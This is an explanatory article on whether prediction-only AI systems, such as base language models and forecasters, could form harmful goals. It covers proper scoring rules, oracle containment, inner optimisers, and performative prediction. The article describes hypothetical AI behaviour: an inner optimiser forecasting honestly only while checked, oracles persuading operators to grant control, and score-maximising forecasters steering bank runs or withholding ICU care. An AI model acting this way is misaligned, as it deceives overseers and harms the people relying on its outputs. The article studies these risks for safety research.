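# Could an AI system trained only to predict form goals that harm people?

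## What a prediction-only AI system is and how it is trained

A prediction-only AI system is a computer model trained only to assign accurate probabilities to data or outcomes. For example, it might take the opening of a sentence and output a probability for each possible next word, or take today's air pressure and wind readings and output a probability of rain tomorrow. Its training does not reward it for anything that happens as a result of its predictions.

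Most concern about advanced AI is about agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal that may conflict with what people want. A predictor doesn't appear to be an agent, since nobody gave it a goal and it only outputs probabilities. Researchers have disagreed for well over a decade about whether that makes it safe, and much of the disagreement depends on how the training works.

### Kinds of predictor

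The best-known predictors are language models, networks that output probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers train them only on this task. The result is usually called a "base model", the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers make chatbots such as ChatGPT by training a base model further. Much of this training rewards the model for answers that people like or that a checker can confirm, and somewhere in the process it stops meeting the definition of a prediction-only system.

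Other predictors have narrower subjects. Event forecasters estimate the probability of events such as a parliament passing a given law by a given date. Weather models give probabilities for rainfall and temperature, and risk scores estimate the chance that a patient falls ill or a borrower stops paying. Ziegel's lecture slides, *Proper scoring rules*, list rain tomorrow in London alongside the default of a credit card client. Statisticians treat the two as the same problem, in which the outcome will be either 0 or 1 and the model predicts a number between them.

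Prediction-only systems differ greatly in how much of the world they must model to predict well. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a language model cannot get very good at predicting human text without some model of people's surroundings, because those surroundings affect what people write. A credit-scoring model can do its job without one. Most of the worry is therefore about language models and any future forecasters of similar breadth.

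### From context to loss to new weights

Training needs a large collection of examples, each with a context and a recorded answer. In supervised learning, people usually supply the answers, for instance by marking X-ray images as healthy or diseased. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data itself. The training program takes an existing text, hides everything after some point, and treats the next token as the answer. Because people don't have to label the examples, the collection can run to trillions of tokens.

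For example, the network might be given the first five words of "The capital of Peru is Lima" as the context. It converts these words into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, in which billions of adjustable parameters, called weights, determine the result. It then outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The probabilities sum to 1, and "Lima" might get 0.60.

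The training program now compares this output with the recorded answer and computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. For language models the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. On a single example it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded token. A probability of 0.60 for "Lima" gives a loss of 0.51, a probability of 0.05 would have given 3.00, and complete certainty would have given 0. Over a whole dataset the quantity to minimise is the average:

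loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(recorded token | preceding tokens)

where N is the number of tokens to predict.

The last step adjusts the network's weights. A calculus procedure called backpropagation calculates how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. Together, these rates are called the gradient. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, usually after averaging the gradient over a batch of examples. If the batch contained only the Peru sentence, the network would then assign "Lima" a probability slightly above 0.60 when given the same five words.

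The rest of training repeats this step on a very large scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data and intermediate versions are open to inspection. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, and its initial training phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. That phase took about nine and a half days on 512 specialised processors and another 35 days on 1,024.

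During this kind of training, the context always comes from the recorded text, even where the network would have continued differently. If the network gives the tenth word a low probability, it still predicts the eleventh from the words the human author wrote. When the network is later used to generate text, a separate procedure picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the distribution a model has learned is different from the text someone draws from it, and that settings outside the network, such as how strongly to favour the most likely token, affect that text.

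Hubinger and colleagues compare pre-training to predicting what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet, which is then collected and filtered into a training file. The model learns to predict that file and can only infer what the file leaves out. They also caution that researchers can't tell from a low loss what computation inside the network produces it. The candidates they list include a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. The loss measures outputs, and in principle quite different computations could produce the same outputs on the training data.

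### Why accurate probabilities score best

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which matters for the safety debate. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what he or she believes. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. In their notation, S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting the distribution P when outcomes follow Q. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q.

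Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% but considers announcing 90%. Brier's penalty is the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. Announcing 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Announcing 90% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, so exaggerating raises it by 0.04. Exaggerating also raises the expected logarithmic penalty, or cross-entropy, but it lowers the expected penalty if the gap is not squared.

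| Expected penalty when the forecaster believes 70% (lower is better) | Reports 70% | Reports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (squared gap) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Absolute gap | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Under the absolute gap, the forecaster does even better by announcing 100%, which brings the expected penalty to 0.30. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) presents a case study of weather forecasts in the Pacific Northwest as a striking example of the problems that appealing but improper scores can cause.

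The Brier score gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects the uncertainty of the weather, and no report can reduce it. The first term grows as the report moves away from the belief, and it is zero only when p = q.

The same mathematics applies to training. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a strictly proper score, averaged over all cases, is lowest only when the forecast for each context equals the true distribution of outcomes given that context. If "Lima" follows a phrase 70% of the time, the best forecast gives "Lima" a probability of 0.70. Real models never quite reach this minimum because their data and size are limited. The choice of scoring rule matters for such imperfect forecasters, since two proper scores can rank the same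 two forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) qualifies the honesty result in two ways. First, the result assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. A forecast of tomorrow's rain meets that condition, but a widely read forecast of a bank's collapse may not, a situation that researchers call performative prediction. Second, the paper's analysis applies to an AI system only if it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to it. A human expert on a Brier-score contract first has a belief and then decides what to report, but a network in training makes no such decision. The training program changes the network's weights until its outputs score well. The theory of scoring rules does not address whether anything inside the finished network represents the score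 or aims at it.

### Prediction and reinforcement learning

The main alternative to prediction is reinforcement learning, which does not need a recorded answer to compare the system's output with. Instead, the system produces an output and a reward signal grades the result. The training program then makes outputs that led to high reward more likely and those that led to low reward less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two common forms in language models. One bases the reward on human preferences between answers, and the other bases it on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works.

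Suppose a city rewards its rain forecasting system according to how few people get hurt in floods. On a day when the evidence supports a 70% chance of heavy rain, announcing 90% might persuade more residents to leave low-lying streets, so training would push the system towards announcing 90%. If the system were instead scored against the rain gauge with the Brier score, the same exaggeration would worsen its expected score by 0.04. Rewarding the system for fewer injuries teaches it to choose numbers for their effects. The city might even want that, but the numbers would no longer be forecasts in the ordinary sense, and a flawed reward would teach the system to choose numbers whose effects the city does not want.

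Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this distinction central to their account of AI risk. They argue that rewarding outputs for their downstream effects, including a human rater's approval, selects for outputs that steer the world. They also see a risk in plain imitation of text, because a model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives.

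The two methods are not sharply separated. One can describe prediction as reinforcement learning with a proper score as the reward, and a maths answer that earns reward for matching the answer key has hardly any consequences beyond that check. Whether the system's output can alter what determines its score matters more than the label. In pre-training it cannot, because the token was recorded before the network produced its probabilities, and the gradient has no term for any effect of the output on that token.

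### Fixed and refreshed data

That last guarantee depends on where the data come from and when. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes a typical dataset of about 12.5 trillion tokens, the latest of them collected in March 2026. The finished model's output cannot have influenced this dataset, because collection ended before anyone used the model. The dataset may still contain text from earlier AI systems, and developers sometimes add material with later uses in mind. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", which are written-out chains of reasoning, in the middle stage of Olmo 3's base training. The model still only learned to predict tokens at that stage, so it remains prediction-only by the definition above, but its training data were no longer simply a sample of what people have written.

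A base model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Lin points out that the model does not keep learning while people use it, even if a chat product gives that impression by storing earlier conversations and feeding them back in as context. Developers can still train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning, in which developers update a released model without repeating the full pre-training. Similarly, the operator of a fraud detector or credit-scoring model may retrain it on new records at regular intervals.

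The earlier argument does not automatically hold when a system is regularly retrained. Suppose a bank uses a risk score when deciding on loans, then trains the next version of the scoring system on the resulting loans. Each update still compares a prediction with a recorded outcome. But the earlier version helped determine which loans were made, and perhaps on what terms, so its outputs affected the data used to train the next version.

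Bengio and colleagues call a training process consequence-invariant when the effects of a model's predictions cannot influence which model it produces. The updates depend only on a fixed dataset and on the assumptions built in at the start, and no one selects among candidate models by what happened after their predictions were used. The second condition is easy to overlook. A company would violate it by training ten predictors on the same fixed dataset and keeping the one whose customers stayed longest, even though customer behavior never affected the gradient updates.

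### The oracle proposal

The hope that this kind of system might be safe is older than modern language models. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the web forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. It concerns machines far more capable than people, and starts from the observation that giving such a machine the right goals had proved considerably harder than expected. If people can't be sure of a machine's goals, they can at least try to take away its means of acting on them. An oracle seemed more benign than a machine that carries out its owner's wishes, or one that acts on its own judgement.

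An oracle's answers also affect the world, because people ask it questions intending to act on the replies. A sufficiently skilled system might word its replies to trick or persuade its operators into giving it more control, and sealing off every other channel would not prevent this. *Thinking inside the box* found considerable difficulties even in this narrow design and reviewed various methods of controlling it.

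This early discussion mostly assumed that the confined AI already had goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues note that past work tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they want to train a predictor so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. This shifts the debate from containment to training, where opinion is still unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues judged in 2023 that carefully prompted predictive models were the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of AI, but also warned of potentially fatal problems with the approach, especially when the model predicts what another AI would write. Bengio and colleagues offer a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about the training and about how rare such predictors are to begin with. The proof applies to a particular design, whose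 first stage has to separate claims that people make from facts about the world. So far, that stage exists only as a set of requirements.

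## What a scenario of harmful goals has to specify

Suppose a health ministry forecasts epidemics with a large neural network that learned to predict case counts, hospital records, news reports and government bulletins. Each Monday, the network gives the probability that next week's infections in each region will fall within various ranges. The ministry publishes these probabilities and uses them to decide where to send doctors and whether to close schools.

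A warning that this invented forecaster could "go wrong" would be true if its forecasts were too low because half the clinics reported late. It would also be true if a program inside the network understated an outbreak to help it spread. These failures have different causes and remedies, and almost no record of forecasts could count against the warning.

Research on AI risk has a similar problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition of "loss of control" that was clear enough to act on, and found none in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling, meaning step-by-step accounts of how harm would occur, among the main gaps in the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named two conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must have capabilities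 that could undermine control, and it must use them, either because someone designed it to or because a technical problem makes it behave in unintended ways. It is harder to explain how a prediction-only system would meet the second condition than the first, since nobody designed it to use its knowledge for anything except prediction.

### The parts of a scenario

A scenario becomes testable once it answers six questions:

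1. Where does the goal sit?
2. What is the goal about, and over what time span?
3. How did training produce it?
4. What does the system know about its own situation?
5. By what route do its outputs cause harm?
6. What observation would show that the scenario is false?

The goal could be in the training objective, if the score favours harmful outputs. It could be in an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for outputs that serve its own objective. It could belong to an agent the network is predicting, such as a minister whose next speech it is continuing. Or it could be in the larger system around the predictor. For example, a short program might use the forecaster to predict the number of recorded cases under each of fifty policies, then put the policy with the lowest number into effect. The forecaster would only be making predictions, but the combined system would pursue low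 recorded cases, and closing the test centres would be an effective way to achieve that.

The time span matters because a goal that concerns only next Monday's score gives no reason to spend years gaining influence over a ministry. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) are most concerned about "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations. They expect a system to learn goals that were consistently correlated with reward in training. Their argument is about models that receive reinforcement learning from human feedback after pre-training, so a scenario about a prediction-only system has to explain separately how lowering the prediction loss could produce a goal that broad.

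Ngo and colleagues also describe situational awareness, the ability to work out which knowledge applies to oneself and to use it when choosing what to do. A system with a lot of it could take into account that it is a neural network, how developers train it, and how people will react to its outputs. Some scenarios depend heavily on this knowledge, and others don't need it.

Anyone who claims that a predictor is safe also needs to specify what evidence would count against the claim. Bengio and colleagues do this for an assumption behind their proof, that dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with a similar training loss. Finding many dangerous ones in such a group would refute the assumption, but finding none would not establish it.

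### What counts as a goal

The strictest common definition of a goal concerns what happens inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap has a purpose its designer gave it, keeping water in a bottle, but it has no goal in this sense because it runs no search. The epidemic forecaster would have a goal if the network considered several possible forecasts, estimated the consequences of each, and output the one that did best on an internal objective.

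In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained why he preferred this to a definition based on behaviour. Suppose developers train a model on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. A model that aims for the arrow and a model that aims for the exit will behave identically until someone moves the arrow. Hubinger argued that researchers have to ask which internal programs the training process favours in order to judge which model is likely to result.

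This definition may leave out systems that matter. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents learned to collect keys and open boxes with them, in an environment with more boxes than keys. When the experimenters gave them more keys than boxes, the agents kept competently collecting keys, even though most were now useless. A network could do that out of something like habit, without comparing plans, and still pursue the wrong thing.

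The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to attribute goals to a system without settling how it works inside. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) summarises it as the view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. The paper turns this view into a measurement by assuming that the system is optimising a particular objective, working out what behaviour to expect, and checking how well that matches what the system does.

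A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by placing actual performance on a scale between random behaviour and full use of the system's abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

If random choices would score 20 on a task, the system's abilities would allow 80, and it scores 50, the result is 0.5.

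*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. A mouse running towards cheese may want that piece, any piece of cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same path fits all three. The epidemic forecaster raises the same difficulty. Its outputs might fit both "predict infections" and "predict recorded infections", which call for different outputs only when people stop getting tested. Talk of goals can still be useful, but a scenario has to name a situation in which the rival goals would lead to different outputs.

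Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) created situations of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told a language model to walk across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. They also recovered a rough map of the grid from the network's internal activity, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. The model was following instructions in a prompt, so the result provides little evidence about whether prediction alone produces goals. The study shows how researchers can check a proposed goal against both behaviour and internal activity, though Arghal and colleagues caution that there is still no established method for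 this.

In *The Scientist AI*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the actions open to a system), each a matter of degree. They argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk. However, a system's affordances are hard to judge from the form of its output. The epidemic forecaster can only output numbers, but if the ministry closes schools whenever a number passes some threshold, the forecaster has considerable power over schools.

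Fornasiere and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. They say a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic score has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does. Suppose the epidemic forecaster's loss counts double whenever an outbreak occurs. If the forecaster believes the chance of an outbreak is q, it gets the best expected score by reporting 2q/(1 + q), so it reports 82% when it believes the chance is 70%. This preference is about which errors to make, and it gives the forecaster no reason to cause an outbreak. A scenario in which the forecaster steers events needs a preference about the events themselves.

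Bengio and colleagues propose that a system shows a statistical sign of aimed behaviour when it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. The difficulty is knowing what unaimed behaviour looks like. If the epidemic forecaster's errors were like coin flips, the chance of forty weekly forecasts in a row being too high would be about one in a trillion. But if its data counted some patients twice, its forecasts could easily be too high every week without it aiming at anything.

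*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) suggests a better test, because it describes goal-directed agents as reaching the same end from many starting points and usually getting around obstacles. If the ministry removes the duplicate patients and the errors disappear, double counting explains them. If the forecasts stay too high after this and several further corrections, always by enough to keep the schools closed, a goal becomes a much more plausible explanation.

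### Misaligned goals and other causes of harm

Harm is goal-driven when a system produces outputs because of what they lead to. If the outputs no longer had that result, they would change, either immediately or after further training. When harm isn't goal-driven, the outputs don't depend on the harmful result in this way.

Ngo and colleagues call a goal aligned to the extent that it matches widespread human preferences about AI behaviour, such as honesty and harmlessness, and misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with them. A misaligned goal doesn't have to involve hostility. One of their examples is the goal of being as convincing as possible, which a model might learn from human raters who sometimes reward false answers.

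*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts severe risks by who or what is at fault. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that it will cause harm. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues say these categories overlap. They use "knowingly" loosely enough to include a bias that the system learned as a kind of instinct, so misalignment in their sense doesn't require an internal search.

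The epidemic forecaster could cause harm without having a misaligned goal. Late reports from clinics could make its numbers too low, which would be an unintentional error. A trader could ask it which false rumour of an outbreak would do the most damage to airline shares, which would be misuse. An accurate forecast of a bad week could also set off panic buying that empties the pharmacies, a side effect that nobody intended.

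Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work well against mistakes, because no adversary is working against it. Better knowledge of the world also helps prevent mistakes. But Ngo and colleagues point out that it may make a system that plans towards the wrong goal more harmful, because the system then plans more competently.

### Four scenarios for the epidemic forecaster

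Each column below is a separate story about the same forecaster. All four are invented, and the details could be different.

| | Steering for accuracy | Inner optimiser | Predicted agent | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal sits | The training objective | A search process inside the network | An official whose emergency plan the network continues | Nowhere |
| What it is about, and for how long | A small gap between forecast and recorded cases, week by week | As much case data as possible, for years | Keeping emergency powers, for months | Does not apply |
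| How training produced it | Repeated retraining on case counts that published forecasts had influenced | More data went along with lower loss, and training found a program that aims at data | The training text included plans by power-seeking officials | The training data came from years when clinics did most of the testing |
| What the system knows of its situation | Possibly nothing, if retraining favours forecasts that come true | That it is a forecaster, and how the ministry responds to it | Nothing about itself, but a lot about such officials | Nothing |
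| Route to harm | A forecast of a severe wave makes residents flee and spread the virus | Low forecasts delay action, and the growing outbreak yields more data | Ministry staff carry out the plan | People now test at home, so forecasts miss cases and hospitals run short of beds |
| What would refute it | A copy trained only on weeks with unpublished forecasts gives the same numbers | Errors are unrelated to how much data an outbreak would yield, and no such search exists in the network | Plans are equally harmful whoever the document names as author | Adding home tests to the records leaves the errors unchanged |

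If the two copies give the same numbers in the test for steering, retraining on published forecasts did not cause the behaviour. A difference does not prove steering, because a model that only predicts would also learn to allow for people's reactions to its forecasts if its training data included them.

The inner optimiser scenario is harder to test. A program with enough situational awareness might forecast honestly whenever the ministry was checking, and in that case a clean record would prove little. The table therefore also mentions a search process that researchers could look for in the network. A scenario in which the program evades every possible check can't be tested before the harm occurs.

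Suppose the ministry finds that forecasts for its largest cities have been too low for two months. This counts against steering for accuracy, because a forecaster that steered successfully would have been right. It isn't evidence for or against the predicted official, who does harm through a written plan. Missing home tests or an inner optimiser could explain the low forecasts, though missing tests are the more ordinary explanation. The ministry can check by adding home tests to the records. The errors should shrink if missing tests caused them, but if an inner optimiser did, the forecasts should stay too low wherever a larger outbreak would produce the most data.

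## The view that accuracy rewards steering events

A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts can score well by describing that outcome accurately or by making it easier to predict. Proper scoring rules reward both, and some researchers have concluded that a system built to maximise its accuracy would have a reason to steer events.

The second reward comes from the q(1 − q) term in the expected Brier penalty, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true chance of the event. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can't reduce this term because it can't change q. But if people act on the forecast, q depends on p, and a forecast that pushes q towards 0 or 1 makes the term smaller. The term is 0.25 when q is 50%, 0.09 when q is 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain.

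Real forecasts do influence outcomes. Mayli M. (2021), in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, describes a coma patient whose doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis. He dies, so the prognosis counts as correct even if he could have recovered. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes a similar complaint about credit scores, which can help cause a default by making loans more expensive. These forecasts do harm while looking accurate, but neither case suggests that the forecast was chosen because it would come true.

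### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a well-known version of the worry, is about a general-purpose prediction machine trained with something like gradient descent. An engineer in the story says the machine doesn't really separate its answer to a question from the observation it expects. If it calculated the probability of an event given that it had predicted the event, the result would always be 100%.

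Demski later discussed the story in the comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a post by the forum user John_Maxwell (2019). To understand what such a machine would do in general, he listed several possibilities. It might come to make self-fulfilling forecasts without choosing them for their score. It might choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast scores best on the current question. It might also come to use strategies that improve its score over many questions rather than on each one. Demski noted that the last of these could happen without the machine doing any planning.

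The forum post *Predictors as Agents* tries to show that a powerful predictor would pick the best-scoring forecast. In its main example, a predictor watches an AI laboratory through a camera while the staff consult its forecasts. Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the system forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, and the post claims that the system would output the one whose outcome was simpler to predict. The post's most extreme example is a speech that causes people who hear it to repeat it and then kill themselves.

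The author has since withdrawn the argument in a note at the top of the post, saying that training would not push the system towards the easier forecast. The argument still applies to a system that does maximise its expected score.

### A forecaster that gains from a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues analysed what maximising the score would involve. They write f(p) for the chance of an event once the forecaster has announced p, and S(p, q) for the expected score for reporting p when the true chance is q, where higher is better. Announcing p therefore has an expected score of S(p, f(p)). A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is accurate once its own effect is counted. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a higher expected score. Forecasting rain doesn't change the chance of rain, so f is constant and the honest forecast is both a fixed point and performatively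 optimal.

Their example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The true chance is 24.6% if the newspaper announces 30%, and 71.8% if it announces 70%. The announcement matches the true chance only at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the results under the quadratic score, which equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty.

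| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain. This is slightly dishonest, since the actual chance is 94.6%, and the inaccuracy lowers the score by 0.006 relative to an accurate forecast of the same outcome. But the announcement also makes the outcome more predictable than an honest announcement of 90% would, and this raises the score by 0.078. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, scores only 0.844 because it still leaves an 8% chance of a run. With a different f, the forecaster might do best by calming everyone down, but in either case the score doesn't measure whether the bank survives.

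The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, gives a similar result. Its penalty for ruling out something that then happens is infinite, so the forecaster no longer benefits from announcing certainty. The forecaster does best by reporting a probability of about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

### Why the best report is usually dishonest

The bank run has several fixed points, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being honest.

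The expected Brier penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance q, plus q(1 − q). At a fixed point the gap is zero, so a very small departure adds almost nothing to the squared term. The same departure usually changes q(1 − q) in proportion to its size. A small move in the right direction therefore lowers the total penalty, unless the forecast has no influence on the event at that point or q is exactly 50%.

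For instance, suppose a party's chance of winning a vote rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point added to the forecast, and the forecast matches the true chance only at 80%. Announcing 80% is honest and scores 0.680. Announcing 90% raises the true chance to only 82%, so the forecast is eight points too high, but it scores 0.692.

A forecaster can also steer events by understating its confidence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) includes a model in which confident forecasts make the result less predictable, for instance because supporters of a sure winner stay at home. Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if the forecast had no effect. Under Chan's formula, the honest forecast is about 78%, because announcing 78% makes the true chance 78%. But the forecaster scores better by announcing 70%, which leads more supporters to vote and gives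 the candidate an 84% chance. Checking only for overconfident forecasts would miss this kind of steering.

In other cases no honest forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care. A predictor that maximised its score would leave these patients with a 90% risk of death.

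### How large the errors can be

A forecaster with little influence can't gain much by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error of an optimal report. With two possible outcomes it is:

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

Here f′(p) measures how strongly the forecast moves the true chance, and G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecast of p. The slope G′(p) measures how much the forecaster gains from a more predictable outcome, and the curvature G″(p) measures how heavily the rule penalizes misreporting. For the quadratic score, the error is at most the influence multiplied by the distance between the report and 50%. In the vote example, this limit is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, which is exactly how much the forecaster exaggerates. For the logarithmic score, the error can't exceed about 0.22 times the strongest influence, or 4.5 points if the influence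 is 0.2.

They also simulated 1,000 random linear relationships between forecast and result, each with five possible outcomes, and found the best report in the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time. The average distance between report and truth was 0.100, and in a quarter of cases it was above about 0.138. A report that wrongly moves seven percentage points from one outcome to another is about 0.1 from the truth. The paper describes errors greater than 5–10% as common in this setting. But the influence in these simulations was random and often strong, so the figures don't indicate how far a real forecaster would stray.

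With two outcomes, a different proper scoring rule could reduce the error by making the best-scoring report as close to honest as the designers want, but it would have to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Suppose that raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by one point, and the designers want errors below about 0.7 percentage points. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes a small mistake near two thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half, so a system trained with it might forecast very badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way the forecast might affect the outcome, even when the strength of that effect is limited.

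### What ordinary training does instead

All these results describe a forecaster that maximises S(p, f(p)), but ordinary training on recorded data doesn't do that. Suppose the newspaper announces p, waits to see whether a run occurs, and records the outcome y as 0 or 1. The training program calculates how the penalty (p − y)² would change if p were slightly different, and it treats y as a fixed number. The average result is 2(p − q), which is zero when the forecast matches the true chance q and has no term for the effect of p on q.

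Treutlein and Hudson, who both worked on the bank-run analysis, describe this as a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome. This kind of training tends towards performatively stable forecasts, meaning that no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes the stable forecast produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the bank-run example, forecasting a run with certainty is performatively optimal but not stable, because a forecast of 94.6% would have scored better on the outcomes of that announcement.

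Suppose the newspaper retrains its system fully after each round of announcements, so that each new forecast equals the chance of a run that the previous forecast produced. Starting from 30%, the forecasts fall to about 25%, 20% and 15%, and eventually settle at 10%. Starting from 70%, they rise slowly to 90%. Even if they started at 100%, they would fall to 94.6%, then 92.6%, and eventually settle at 90%.

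This removes the reward for causing a panic, but a panic can still result. A first forecast of 55% leads to a 10% chance of a run on the bank, while a first forecast of 65% leads to a 90% chance, and the forecaster looks equally accurate either way. Treutlein and Hudson still consider this safer than maximising the score, because the forecasts are honest and the system doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. People could also try to use it only where there is a single fixed point and it is harmless. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest predictors would forecast only things they can't influence.

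*Predictors as Agents* withdrew its original argument for the same reason. Suppose a system outputs forecast A 70% of the time and forecast B 30% of the time, and each comes true whenever the system outputs it. The new data will then contain A 70% of the time, which is what the system already predicts. Even if B is much easier to predict in detail, training will improve the system's model of each case without making B more frequent. According to the paper, the mix will probably drift depending on what is simple for the learning process to learn, which could still produce strange results.

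Demski described how steering could emerge without any search for a better score. Suppose someone regularly asks the predictor what he is going to do, and then often does it. As his behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns which forecasts work best as suggestions, and this makes his behaviour more regular still. The two eventually reach a fixed point without either aiming for one. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who cause something similar by repeating a question until the answers stop changing. Each new answer takes account of the previous one, so the process ends at a forecast that still holds after it is published.

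A language model trained once on old text lacks even this loop during training. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on John_Maxwell's post, argued that if models' predictions affected the training data, training would favour models that find fixed points. He agreed that a model trained on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way.

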